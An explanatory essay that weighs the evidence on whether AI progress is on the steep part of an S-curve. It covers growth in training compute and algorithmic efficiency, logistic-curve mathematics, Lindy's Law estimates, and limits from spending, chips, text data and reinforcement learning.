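# Is AI progress on the steep part of an S-curve? The evidence from hardware growth and algorithmic efficiency

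## What the claim says and how its parts are measured

Most progress in artificial intelligence (AI) over the past decade has come from training neural networks, which are programs with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers run a network over training data and change the values step by step to improve its output. More computation in training has tended to produce more capable systems, and so have better methods and better data. Forecasters therefore follow two inputs. One is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. The other is algorithmic efficiency, which describes how little training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of capability.

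The claim is that AI hardware and algorithmic efficiency are both growing by orders of magnitude (factors of ten), that their effects multiply, and that AI is therefore advancing unusually fast at present. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times more computing power, investment in AI hardware grows about 2.5 times, and algorithms become about 3 times more efficient. The product is 11.25, which the report rounds down to a tenfold gain per year. At that rate, the gain over a decade would be a factor of ten billion. The report also warns that each estimate is uncertain and that the errors compound when the factors multiply.

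People who accept numbers like these can still mean different things by "the steep part of the curve". Some mean lasting exponential growth, by the same factor every year for many years. Others think AI is near the middle of an S-curve, which looks exponential at first, is steepest halfway up and then flattens towards a ceiling. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) argues for the S-curve. Its fitted model puts the fastest growth of base models just after September 2024 and projects a plateau in the near future. Still others expect an acceleration, with the yearly growth factor rising as AI systems do more and more of the research. The extreme form is hyperbolic growth, where the growth rate increases with the growing quantity, so that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions in any real system to lower the growth rate well before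 then, which would eventually turn an acceleration into an S-curve.

### The logistic curve and two meanings of "steep"

Pierre François Verhulst devised the standard S-curve, the logistic curve, in the 1830s to describe a population that runs into limits on its resources. Its formula is

y = L / (1 + e^(-k(t - t0)))

Here y is the quantity at time t, L is the ceiling, t0 is the date at which y reaches half the ceiling, and k is the growth rate that the quantity would keep if the ceiling were infinitely far away. The actual growth rate at any moment, as a proportion of the current size, is

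k(1 - y/L)

The ecology text *Density-dependent growth* gives the same rule for a population N with a carrying capacity K: dN/dt = rN(1 - N/K). A population at 1% of K grows at 99% of the rate it would have with no limit. At 10% of K it grows at 90% of that rate, and at half of K it grows at 50%.

The slowdown in logistic growth is easy to miss before the midpoint. For a quantity that doubles every year at the start, a fiftyfold rise from 1% to 50% of the ceiling takes 6.6 years on a logistic curve, compared with 5.6 years on a pure exponential.

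Whether a curve looks steep depends on the axes. On a linear chart, steepness is the absolute amount added per year, which is the growth rate times the current size. For a logistic curve, this peaks at the inflection point, where the curve reaches half its ceiling. On a logarithmic chart, where equal vertical distances stand for equal factors, steepness is the growth rate. An exponential curve is a straight line on this chart, while a logistic curve starts out almost straight and steepest, then flattens, losing half its slope by the inflection point. A technology can therefore be adding more per year than ever even though its growth rate has already fallen substantially.

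The opposite mistake is also common. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that an exponential on a linear chart looks as though it has just taken off, wherever the chart stops, because each doubling adds as much as all the earlier growth together. A near-vertical line on such a chart therefore fits a lasting exponential, the middle of an S-curve and the start of an acceleration equally well. A logarithmic chart helps distinguish them, because an exponential stays straight, an S-curve bends down and an acceleration bends up, although the early part of an S-curve is also nearly straight.

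Another transformation, plotting the logarithm of y/(L - y) against time, turns a logistic curve into a straight line. The mathematics magazine Plus shows this with the share of Covid cases that came from the Omicron variant as it displaced Delta. The method works for a variant because its share cannot exceed 100%, so the ceiling, L, is known in advance. Nobody knows the ceiling for AI capability, if there is one, so anyone who fits an S-curve has to estimate L from data that may all lie far below it.

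### What goes into training compute

The growth of training compute has several sources, and some of them can last longer than others. For a single training run, the total is roughly a product of four factors:

training compute = spending on chips × price-performance × share of the chips used × training time

Price-performance is the computing power that a dollar of hardware buys. The share used is the fraction of a developer's chips used for this one run, while the rest serve customers or run experiments. A fifth factor, utilisation, accounts for the gap between a chip's rated speed and the speed it reaches in practice. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI trends, found that utilisation improved by a factor of only about 1.1 a year among the 22 models with estimates, and left it out of its breakdown.

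Genewein and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs have grown about 4 times a year over the past decade. Their figures for price-performance and investment multiply to 3.75, which accounts for nearly all of that growth. Epoch AI estimates that training time for leading language models has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to longer training. The two accounts cannot simply be added together, because they use different data and periods, and because a longer run also counts as higher spending when a developer rents chips by the hour.

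Of the four factors, the share of chips used cannot rise above 100%, and training time has a practical limit because a run that lasts too long finishes with outdated chips and methods. Epoch AI puts the economic limit at about nine months and expects leading developers to reach it around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. After that, only spending and price-performance can keep the total rising. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the latest growth in AI computing capacity at 2.6 times a year. If that pace continues, training runs can grow 4 times a year only by taking longer or using a larger share of the chips.

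Developers use compute for pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents, and picks up language and general knowledge as it does so. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Inference means running a trained model, for example to answer a question or write a program. Training compute includes pretraining and reinforcement learning but not inference for customers, although that inference uses chips that could otherwise be used for training.

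### Effective compute and where the idea came from

Researchers put hardware and algorithms on one scale using effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. Epoch AI explains it with a graph of capability against training compute. A better method shifts the line to the left, because the same capability now needs fewer operations. If a new method needs a third of the compute, a run of 10^25 FLOP with it matches a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP with the old one, so its compute-equivalent gain is 3. OpenAI has compared this to adjusting dollars for inflation, since a fixed amount of compute accomplished more in 2019 than in 2012.

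The definition assumes that the old and new lines are parallel, so that an innovation saves the same factor of compute at every scale. Some innovations save far more in large runs than in small ones, so no single number describes their gain. The word "algorithmic" is also a little misleading, because the usual measurements include gains from better data. These measurements capture reinforcement learning and other later stages of training poorly, because developers publish little about the compute these stages use. Estimates of effective compute are therefore much less certain than estimates for chips. The Epoch AI explanation gives a rough guess that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

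Researchers at OpenAI developed the two-factor account. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) trained a series of well-known image classifiers and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet, the network that set off the wave of interest in deep learning in 2012. By 2019 the requirement had fallen by a factor of 44, a halving every 16 months. For the six years up to 2018, they multiplied a 25-fold efficiency gain by the 300,000-fold growth in the compute of the largest training runs, which gave a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They multiplied the two because researchers had more compute and each unit of it could do more. They described this part of the paper as more speculative than the rest.

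Danny Hernandez later gave a rough split of the hardware side in Clearer Thinking's *How quickly is AI advancing?* (2023), crediting about 8x of the growth between 2012 and 2018 to cheaper computation and around 40,000x to higher spending. He trusted the spending trend least. He thought it had already slowed from about 8x a year to between 2x and 4x, and he found it hard to see how it could avoid becoming an S-curve as the cost of a model moved into the billions. He considered the hardware and algorithmic trends a safe bet to continue for another ten or twenty years.

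Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used the same factors to argue about when human-level AI might arrive in a 2023 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. He cited doubling times of about six months for budgets, two years for hardware efficiency and less than a year for algorithms. Together these imply at least 11-fold growth a year, close to the 2026 DeepMind figure, although budgets contributed more of the growth in Shulman's version. Compute for AI had grown by more than 20 orders of magnitude since the early 1950s, and nearly half of that growth had come since 2010. He argued that if human-level AI requires some unknown amount of compute, the chance of reaching that amount in a given year is much higher when compute is growing several times faster than before, and drops when the expansion ends.

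Shulman cautioned against treating the inputs as separate. More compute lets researchers run more experiments and find better algorithms, and some improvements help only in large models. Part of what looks like software progress may therefore depend on hardware growth.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that training compute grows 4 times a year and efficiency 3 times a year. Effective compute then grows 12 times a year and doubles about every 3.3 months (12 × log 2 / log 12). Now suppose one factor drops to 1.4 times a year. Compute would grow at roughly that rate if spending stopped growing and only price-performance improved. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch, described such an outcome in *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down* (Henshall, 2023), in which companies raise their budgets until a bigger run no longer repays its cost, and compute then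 grows only as fast as it gets cheaper.

| Compute per year | Efficiency per year | Effective compute per year | Doubling time | Gain after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 3x | 12x | 3.3 months | about 1,700x |
| 1.4x | 3x | 4.2x | 5.8 months | 74x |
| 4x | 1.4x | 5.6x | 4.8 months | 176x |
| 1.4x | 1.4x | 2x | 12.4 months | 7.5x |

If compute slows and efficiency does not, effective compute still doubles about every six months, but after three years the total is about 23 times smaller than it would have been without the slowdown. On a logarithmic chart, the line would bend to a gentler slope but not level off. An S-curve in spending therefore does not produce an S-curve in effective compute, as long as another factor in the product keeps growing. The bottom row shows the case in which both factors slow. This case matters if Shulman's caution is right and efficiency gains depend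 on growing compute, because a hardware slowdown would then slow efficiency gains too.

### Inputs and capability

Effective compute is an input, and how it affects what a system can do is a separate question. Genewein and colleagues set out the range of possibilities. If returns diminish so that each equal gain in capability requires multiplying effective compute by the same factor, exponential growth in effective compute gives only linear progress. If capability grows in proportion to effective compute, progress is exponential too.

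Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a rough estimate of the first kind. GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times more effective compute than GPT-3.5 and scored about one human standard deviation higher on exams with a known spread of human scores. Other comparisons gave similar results, so the estimate is about one standard deviation per tenfold increase, with large error bars. At that rate, growth of 12 times a year would bring slightly more than one standard deviation a year, and growth of 4.2 times a year would bring about 0.6. The yearly gain in capability would therefore fall by about two fifths, which is less than the drop in input growth in the table above might suggest.

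The shape of the trend also depends on the measure. If an index rises by a fixed number of points for each tenfold increase in inputs, steady exponential growth in those inputs appears as a straight line. The same models can show exponential progress on another measure, such as the length of the tasks they complete. Accuracy on a single test must level off even if models keep improving, because it cannot exceed 100%. Hernandez said in the Clearer Thinking interview that trends are smooth when averaged over many benchmarks but noisy on individual ones.

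Equal steps on an index can also have very different effects. Hernandez's example was speech recognition, which improved steadily for years while users found it frustrating, then became broadly useful once accuracy reached about 95%.

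## The view that the growth will continue for years

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, holds this view. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he wrote that every few months the public decides that AI is hitting a wall or that some breakthrough will change everything, while the models' abilities keep rising smoothly. He called further growth "not certain" but pointed to a record of about ten years. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that one or two more years of the same scaling would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". By this he means AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can run in millions of copies.

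Amodei bases his case on past growth, and the usual reply is that every exponential ends. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ("sigmoid" is another word for an S-curve; Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander grants that no process can grow forever. But this was equally true in every earlier year of the trend, so it doesn't help predict when the trend will end. The early data are little help either. Anyone who expects AI progress to flatten soon therefore needs a reason specific to AI.

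### Slowdowns that forecasters called too early

Alexander collects cases in which experts expected a trend to level off and it did not. For example, the United Nations repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would soon start to fall more slowly, but they kept falling at the same pace. Alexander thinks the decline may have stopped in South Korea in 2025, though it continues in Colombia and Chile.

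Solar power has a similar history. The International Energy Agency's yearly *World Energy Outlook*, which Alexander attributes to a "World Energy Organization", repeatedly projected that new installations would level off, but they kept growing. He says that deployment grew at the same rate every year, but the rate varied a good deal. Many of the agency's projections were scenarios based on existing policy rather than best guesses, though they were still too low for many years in a row. Alexander's top example is about AI itself. A Wharton School team fitted a flattening curve to AI task lengths in early 2026, and he reports that the next model did not follow it.

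These cases show that "it has to slow down some time" is a poor basis for predicting when growth will slow. But Alexander chose them because the forecasts were wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often early predictions of a slowdown fail. Solar power was also far below a visible ceiling, the world's demand for energy, when the forecasts failed, and nobody can say with confidence that the same is true of AI.

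Alexander also gives a case in which growth stopped. The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engines, from propellers to turbojets to what he calls ramjets. Each type improved until it neared its limits, and then a better one replaced it. The record has stayed at about 3,500 km/h since the Lockheed SR-71 set it in 1976, with turbojets that worked partly as ramjets at top speed. The rocket-powered X-15 had flown about twice as fast in 1967, so the record stalled largely because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation of engines.

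### What the age of a trend can tell

Alexander proposes Lindy's Law for trends whose causes nobody understands. Under this rule of thumb, a process will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. He compares two geysers. If one last erupted 100,000 years ago, it is very unlikely to erupt within the next hour, because a visitor would have to arrive at the very end of a very long cycle. An eruption within the hour is quite likely if the other geyser erupted ten minutes ago.

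The calculation assumes that the observer arrives at a random moment in the life of the trend. Any share of its total life, from 0 to 100%, is then equally likely to have passed. A trend that has run for t years will end within s more years only if more than t/(t + s) of its life is already over, which gives

P(end within s years) = 1 - t/(t + s) = s/(t + s)

Alexander notes that most people date the era of scaling from 2019, so t, the trend's age in years, is 7. The trend then has a 2/9, or 22%, chance of ending within two years, a 50% chance of lasting at least seven more, and a 41% chance of lasting at least ten more.

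In Bayesian terms, the formula assumes a prior probability proportional to 1/T, where T is the trend's total length. Under this prior, a length between 1 and 10 years is as likely as one between 10 and 100. The chance of observing a trend at a given age is also proportional to 1/T, because a longer trend can be observed at more ages. The probability after the observation therefore falls as 1/T², which is a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1. Alexander mentions the Pareto assumption but says he does not know what it means for AI.

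The exponent makes a large difference. Alexander first states the rule in terms of the average, then in terms of the median. With an exponent of 1, the median remaining life is seven years, but the mean is infinite. A mean of seven years requires an exponent of 2, which raises the chance of the growth ending within two years to 1 - (7/9)², or 40%.

The choice of start date matters even more.

| Start of the trend | Years so far | Chance of ending within 2 years | Within 5 years |
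|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computation, 1960s | 60 | 3% | 8% |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 14 | 12.5% | 26% |
| GPT-1, 2018 | 8 | 20% | 38% |
| "Scaling era", 2019 | 7 | 22% | 42% |
| Faster progress at Anthropic, October 2025 | 1 | 67% | 83% |

The last row comes from a study by METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026), the company's test scores began rising about twice as fast around October 2025. Alexander applies his rule to the time since a trend last changed shape, so an acceleration resets that time to zero. The rule also doesn't predict whether the next change will be a slowdown or another acceleration.

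The assumption of a random moment is also doubtful, since people tend to ask when a trend will end once it has become conspicuous. The rule would have done badly on airspeed. By 1976 the record had been rising for about seventy years, so the formula would have put the chance of the rise ending within two years below 3%, and it ended that year. One case can't refute a 3% estimate, because every long trend has a final two years. But someone who knew the cost of a faster aircraft and the potential demand for one could have made a much better forecast.

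Alexander agrees that knowledge of the causes should replace the rule. He offers the rule as a default for people who distrust detailed forecasts, and he asks anyone who predicts an early plateau either to model data-centre growth and algorithmic progress or to explain why the default does not apply. This is fair, but the rule only weakly supports long forecasts, since it gives only even odds that the trend will last seven more years. Some causes are also well understood. For instance, Epoch AI bases its limit on the length of training runs on the economics of training, not on the age of the trend.

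### New methods in place of old ones

The airspeed record kept rising for decades, even though every engine type had its limits, because a new type arrived before the old one reached them. People who expect AI progress to continue see a similar sequence in its methods. Pretraining came first, and it depends on a supply of text that grows more slowly than the models. Developers then used reinforcement learning to teach models to reason through a problem in many steps before answering, which also let them get better answers by using more compute on each question. Developers now train models as agents that use software tools and carry out long tasks, and their attempts provide new training data.

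Genewein and colleagues write that over the past year, later training stages, often built on artificial reinforcement learning tasks, have started to match and overtake pretraining in compute use. In Patel's February interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Amodei argued that reinforcement learning improves with scale in the same way as pretraining. He predicted his "country of geniuses" within one to three years, although the interview's title could suggest that he expects a plateau.

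The argument depends on new methods continuing to arrive fast enough. Suppose each method multiplies capability by ten over its useful life and then stops helping. If a new one arrives every two years, capability grows by a factor of about 3.2 a year. If one arrives every four years, that factor falls to about 1.8, and if no more arrive, growth ends once the last method is used up. A smooth trend therefore requires a steady rate of invention, and AI has had only two or three such transitions from which to judge that rate. Alexander himself notes that researchers keep finding ways around data shortages and asks how long they can continue.

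AI methods also build on one another in a way that aircraft engines did not. Reasoning training starts from a pretrained model, and agents depend on both. A new method keeps the gains of earlier ones, but weaknesses in the earlier methods could also limit it. Part of the recent gain came from a one-time shift of compute into reinforcement learning. Once reinforcement learning takes up most of the compute budget, its compute can grow only as fast as the budget does.

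Genewein and colleagues distinguish extensions of the current approach, such as longer memory or learning after deployment, from paradigm shifts, such as a new architecture or a different kind of hardware. They expect that human-level AI will need some of the extensions, which large research communities are already working on. They consider paradigm shifts nearly impossible to forecast, but think researchers are likely to find them in response to hitting a ceiling.

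### Continued scaling and its frictions

Genewein and colleagues think that the current pace could last until at least the end of the decade, which would raise effective compute about a thousandfold. They consider it equally possible that AI under the current paradigm reaches its limits by then. For each possible friction they list, they also describe developments that could offset it.

| Friction | How it could slow progress | What could offset it |
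|---|---|---|
| Data | High-quality text for training runs out | Synthetic data, simulations, data from models' own attempts at tasks |
| Cost and resources | Investment, chips and energy cannot keep growing fast enough | Revenue from AI, higher efficiency, more construction |
| Limits of neural networks | Large pretrained networks cannot reach human-level general ability | Extensions of current methods or a new paradigm |
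| Harder research | Researchers make the easy discoveries first | AI systems that make research more efficient |
| Abstraction | Models trained on human concepts fail to form new ones | Learning through interaction, large groups of AI systems |
| Evaluation | Developers lack good tests of superhuman general ability | AI-generated tests, open-ended goals such as scientific progress |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, public backlash or regulation hold developers back | Economic and military competition |

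The data problem shows how such an offset might work. Training a model repeatedly on its own unfiltered output can make it stagnate or get worse. But a model that spends extra compute searching for a better answer can produce examples above its usual standard, and developers can train the next model on them. DeepMind's AlphaZero used this kind of loop to reach superhuman strength at chess and Go. Those games have clear rules and outcomes, whereas many useful tasks have no reliable automatic score. Self-generated data therefore helps only where developers can tell good attempts from bad ones, which links the data problem to the evaluation problem.

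As evidence that research is getting harder, Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. But they argue that developers could multiply automated researchers far faster than universities can train human ones. Several of the other offsets also rely on AI helping with the work, so the case for steady growth partly depends on the case for self-improvement.

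A more modest version of the view is that a given AI task will keep getting cheaper, even without larger budgets or better frontier models. Genewein and colleagues estimate that if investment stopped growing but hardware and algorithms kept improving, the computing cost of a fixed task would still fall at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. AI would then keep spreading into new uses after progress at the frontier had slowed, although users of the most advanced systems might see less of the saving if those systems still needed a lot of compute.

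### Earlier forecasts of a plateau

In a series he began shortly after GPT-4's release in 2023, Brian Chau predicted that AI progress would slow. He argued that the methods behind machine learning follow S-curves and had already stagnated or would probably do so within ten years. He wrote that much of the hardware gain had come from running operations in parallel and from writing chip instructions specifically for machine learning. He compared writing these instructions to removing a wasteful stage between a power plant and its customers, which an engineer can do only once.

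Chau also thought cost would soon become a serious constraint. He cited an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that a model with one trillion parameters (adjustable values) would cost about $300 million to train, and one with ten trillion about $30 billion. The estimate assumed dense models, which use all their parameters for every piece of text. Developers have since moved towards sparse models, which use only part of the network at a time and so need much less computation for their size. Developers have also kept raising their budgets.

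Chau put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 5%, and neither that date nor the end of his ten-year window has arrived. But he also wrote, wrongly, that progress was "slowing down or close to slowing down" and that economic forecasts should assume capabilities close to those of 2023. Genewein and colleagues list what AI systems had done by 2026, including translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Chau acknowledged that new sources of growth sometimes make up for a slowdown elsewhere, but he thought this unlikely for AI.

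The reports of a "pretraining wall" in late 2024 were only about pretraining, though some commentators took them to mean that AI as a whole was about to stall. According to news coverage that November, leading laboratories were getting smaller improvements than they had expected from larger pretraining runs. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start his own company, said that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off.

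The broad reading failed, because reasoning training was already producing large gains. The narrow claim is harder to judge. The shift of compute towards reinforcement learning could reflect weaker returns from pretraining, or just that reinforcement learning had become the better investment. Pretraining has not stopped improving. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that in November 2026 OpenAI published a record of how its pretraining perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, had improved over time.

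The latest data show no sign of flattening. METR's best estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate covers only tasks that are easy to measure and relies partly on three unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that the data from public models alone would also fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Both readings count against a plateau in 2026, but if the rate did double, the trend is no longer a steady exponential.

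### A slowdown by choice

In September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly because he was concerned that capabilities could outrun efforts to understand and control them. He wrote that progress "will still seem fast" under his proposal, according to Singh's *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (2026).

According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic has since moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wants to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour follows its developers' intentions) first, and will wait longer if those improvements are not ready by January. The delay is modest evidence that Anthropic still expects substantial gains from pretraining, since it wants better safeguards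 before the next run.

A single delay of this size would barely show on a long-term chart. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a developer that waits six weeks has about 23% less at any later date than it would have had without the delay, and the growth rate stays the same. Amodei also wants governments to have the power to block the training or use of models that fall short of safety standards. If governments used that power repeatedly, the growth rate itself could fall, even while chips and algorithms kept improving.

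## The view that this is a one-time expansion

Progress could also slow without anyone choosing to slow it. People who hold this view think AI developers are using up reserves that they can use only once. Developers have gone from spending millions of dollars on a model to billions, from training on a small part of the internet's text to most of the useful part, and from almost no reinforcement learning to a great deal. Each move brought a period of very fast growth that nobody can repeat.

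### How long the next 2,000-fold increase would take

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) works out what happens to training compute once budgets stop rising. It compares the largest systems of connected chips available for a single training run.

| Year | Training system | Operations per second | Cost | Compute for one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 chips (GPT-4) | 7.2 × 10^18 | not given | 2 × 10^25 FLOP |
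| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | 10^20 | $4–5 billion | 3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | 1.1 × 10^21 | $22–28 billion | 4 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 2028 (projected) | on trend | 1.5 × 10^22 | $140 billion | 5 × 10^28 FLOP |

The speed of these systems rises about 160-fold in the four years to 2026, or by a factor of 3.55 a year. Between the 2024 and 2026 systems, cost grows by a factor of 2.35 a year, while a dollar buys about 1.42 times as much computing power each year as the year before. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about 70% of the growth.

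Nesov considered the $140 billion system of 2028 "borderline plausible". At the same pace, a 2030 system would cost $770 billion, and he doubted that anyone would pay this unless AI had become much more capable by then. If spending stopped growing after 2028, compute would grow only as fast as it got cheaper, about 1.4 times a year. It would then double every two years or so, instead of every six or seven months. Training systems would have become about 2,000 times faster between 2022 and 2028, and the time needed to repeat this would be

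ln 2,000 / ln 1.4 = 22.6 years

That puts the end of the next 2,000-fold increase at around 2050.

A slower rate matters because large improvements need enormous increases in compute. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, says in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026) that a model's loss, which measures its errors in predicting text, is roughly proportional to compute raised to the power of -0.05. Halving the loss therefore takes 20 doublings of compute, a factor of about a million. That would take 11 years if compute grew 3.55 times a year and 41 years if it grew 1.4 times a year. These figures show the effect of the growth rate but do not predict when AI will reach any particular ability, because loss is only loosely related to usefulness and better algorithms reduce the compute needed.

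Nesov's forecast assumes that AI has no transformative commercial success before the end of the decade and that reinforcement learning does not produce broad new capabilities. He did not particularly expect both assumptions to hold, but could not confidently rule it out.

### Chip makers' margins and chip output

Readers of the essay thought 1.4 times a year was too low. Part of the price of a training system is Nvidia's profit, which competition would reduce if demand stopped growing. Nesov replied that such savings could cut a system's cost by at most about 60%. The same money would then buy 2.5 times as much compute, less than three years of growth at the slow rate. If the price cut came before 2030, it would also add to the fast period and make the later slowdown look sharper.

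Another reader estimated the growth of training compute from chips instead of dollars, using computing power per unit of chip area, the chip area produced for AI, and the share of that area used in one run. The reader expected these to grow by factors of 1.35, 1.65 and 1.5 a year in the near term, or about 3.3 combined, which roughly matches Nesov's figure. AI used only 5–10% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the main manufacturer, so it could expand by taking over capacity from other products, but only once. The share of chips used in one run would also stop rising. After that, the reader expected production to grow by a factor of 1.3 a year and computing power per unit of area by 1.2, or 1.56 combined.

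Nesov reached almost the same number by estimating growth in spending. He noted that the largest technology companies of 2025 could invest three to four times as much a year, after inflation, as the largest projects of the dot-com boom had cost 25 years earlier. Similar growth would multiply AI budgets by about 1.1 each year. Combined with 1.4 for price-performance, this gives about 1.55, which both sides accepted as plausible.

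| Assumption | Growth per year | Doubling time | Time for another 2,000x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of 2022–2028 | 3.55x | 7 months | 6 years |
| Nesov's original slowdown | 1.4x | 25 months | 23 years |
| Revised slowdown | 1.55x | 19 months | 17 years |
| Production and efficiency both grow 1.2x | 1.44x | 23 months | 21 years |

The revision moves the date from about 2050 to about 2045, and growth is still nearly three times slower on a logarithmic chart. The reader who counted chips thought the case in the last row was quite possible. That case is consistent with a figure Rob Wiblin gave in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded in July. He said the number of machines for printing advanced chips is growing only about 20% a year.

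Nesov pictured a crash in the early 2030s rather than a smooth shift to the lower growth rate. Many AI companies would go bankrupt, and investment would then grow faster from a lower base. One objection is that the slowdown could be worse than he calculated, because chip makers fund research from growing sales, and price-performance might also stall if those sales level off. Nesov agreed that this would deepen the slowdown, but he kept 1.4 as a reference point because the trend had lasted for decades while its causes changed.

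### The spending ceiling and the money spent in 2026

Wiblin puts the industry's capital spending on AI at about $600 billion in 2026. That is over four times the $140 billion cost of Nesov's 2028 system, but it covers many companies' data centres, and much of that capacity serves customers. Nesov assumed that one company could put two years of investment into a training system. The 2028 system would then need $70 billion a year, or about 12% of the 2026 total, which looks affordable. The $770 billion system would need $385 billion a year, nearly two thirds of that total. His ceiling for 2030 therefore still looks reasonable unless total investment keeps growing quickly.

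Whether spending slows around 2028 depends on revenue. Using the existing technology giants as a guide, Nesov estimated that a product mildly useful to everyone in the world earns around $100 billion a year. Wiblin reported that OpenAI and Anthropic together were on course for annualised revenue of over $200 billion by the end of 2026. That would average over $100 billion each, two years before Nesov's projected slowdown. This makes a halt in spending around 2028 less likely, though investors would still need far more revenue to justify the next increase. Wiblin estimated that the data centres under construction in 2026 would have to bring in about $600 billion a year to earn a good return.

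The leading developers can also take a larger share of the world's chips. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of global AI compute. If their combined share is 25%, and their compute grows 3.55-fold a year while the world's supply grows 2.5-fold, they would be using the entire supply in about four years. Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic's share to grow for the next few years, after which continued scaling would require an economic transformation.

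### The supply of text

Pretraining also draws on a limited stock of human writing. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter the model uses, so a run's compute is C = 6NT, where N is the number of parameters in use and T the number of tokens. If the best ratio of tokens to parameters is r, the text that a run needs is

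T = √(rC/6)

Nesov argued that sparse models make the shortage worse. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that the best ratio for dense models is about 20 tokens per parameter, and Meta later measured about 40 in a larger run with its own data. Sparse models need less compute for the same quality but more text for each active parameter. A model that uses 1/8 of its parameters at a time needs about three times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, and one that uses 1/32 needs about six times as many.

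| Type of model | Tokens per active parameter | 2026 run (4 × 10^27 FLOP) | 2028 run (5 × 10^28 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, Chinchilla ratio | 20 | 115 trillion | 410 trillion |
| Dense, Meta's ratio | 40 | 160 trillion | 580 trillion |
| Sparse, 1/8 active | 120 | 280 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
| Sparse, 1/32 active | 240 | 400 trillion | 1,400 trillion |

Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout, both released in 2025, were trained on 36 trillion and 40 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion before filtering. Developers can also reuse text. One study found that training on the same data five times works almost as well as having five times as much new data, and that up to 15 passes are still somewhat useful. Five passes over 40 trillion tokens would supply half of what the sparsest model of 2026 needs. The 2028 version would need 14 passes over 100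 trillion tokens, and Nesov doubted that this would work well.

The repetition study used datasets of less than a trillion tokens, and a reader pointed out that larger collections may already explain the same facts many times, which would make further passes less useful. But the study found that two passes over the better half of a dataset beat one pass over all of it, so careful selection can make the supply of text last longer. The ratios in the table are optimal values, not minimums, so a developer with too little text can still train a larger or less sparse model, but it will use its compute less efficiently. A shortage of text is therefore more likely to reduce the gains from pretraining than to end them on a particular date.

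Larger models were still bringing gains in 2026. Wiblin repeats a rumour that Anthropic's Mythos had about five times as many parameters as the company's earlier Opus models. According to Anthropic's own capability index, Mythos brought about six months of normal progress in three months, and its successor two months later improved at the old rate. Wiblin suggests that each new, larger pretraining run may bring a similar jump. If so, the cost of the next jump would matter more than how long ago the last one happened.

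### Reinforcement learning from a small base

The growth of reinforcement learning has been cheap because developers started with so little of it. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), shows how this changes as it catches up with pretraining. If pretraining costs 1 unit, the sums are:

| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Increase in total for the last tenfold step |
|---|---|---|
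| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09x |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8x |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5x |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2x |

A developer can expand reinforcement learning a hundredfold, from 1% of pretraining compute to 100%, while only doubling total training compute. Another hundredfold increase would multiply the total by about 50. In October 2025, Ord thought that most leading developers were close to using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Genewein and colleagues found that later training stages have started to overtake pretraining, which suggests that much of the expansion possible with a relatively small increase in total compute is now over.

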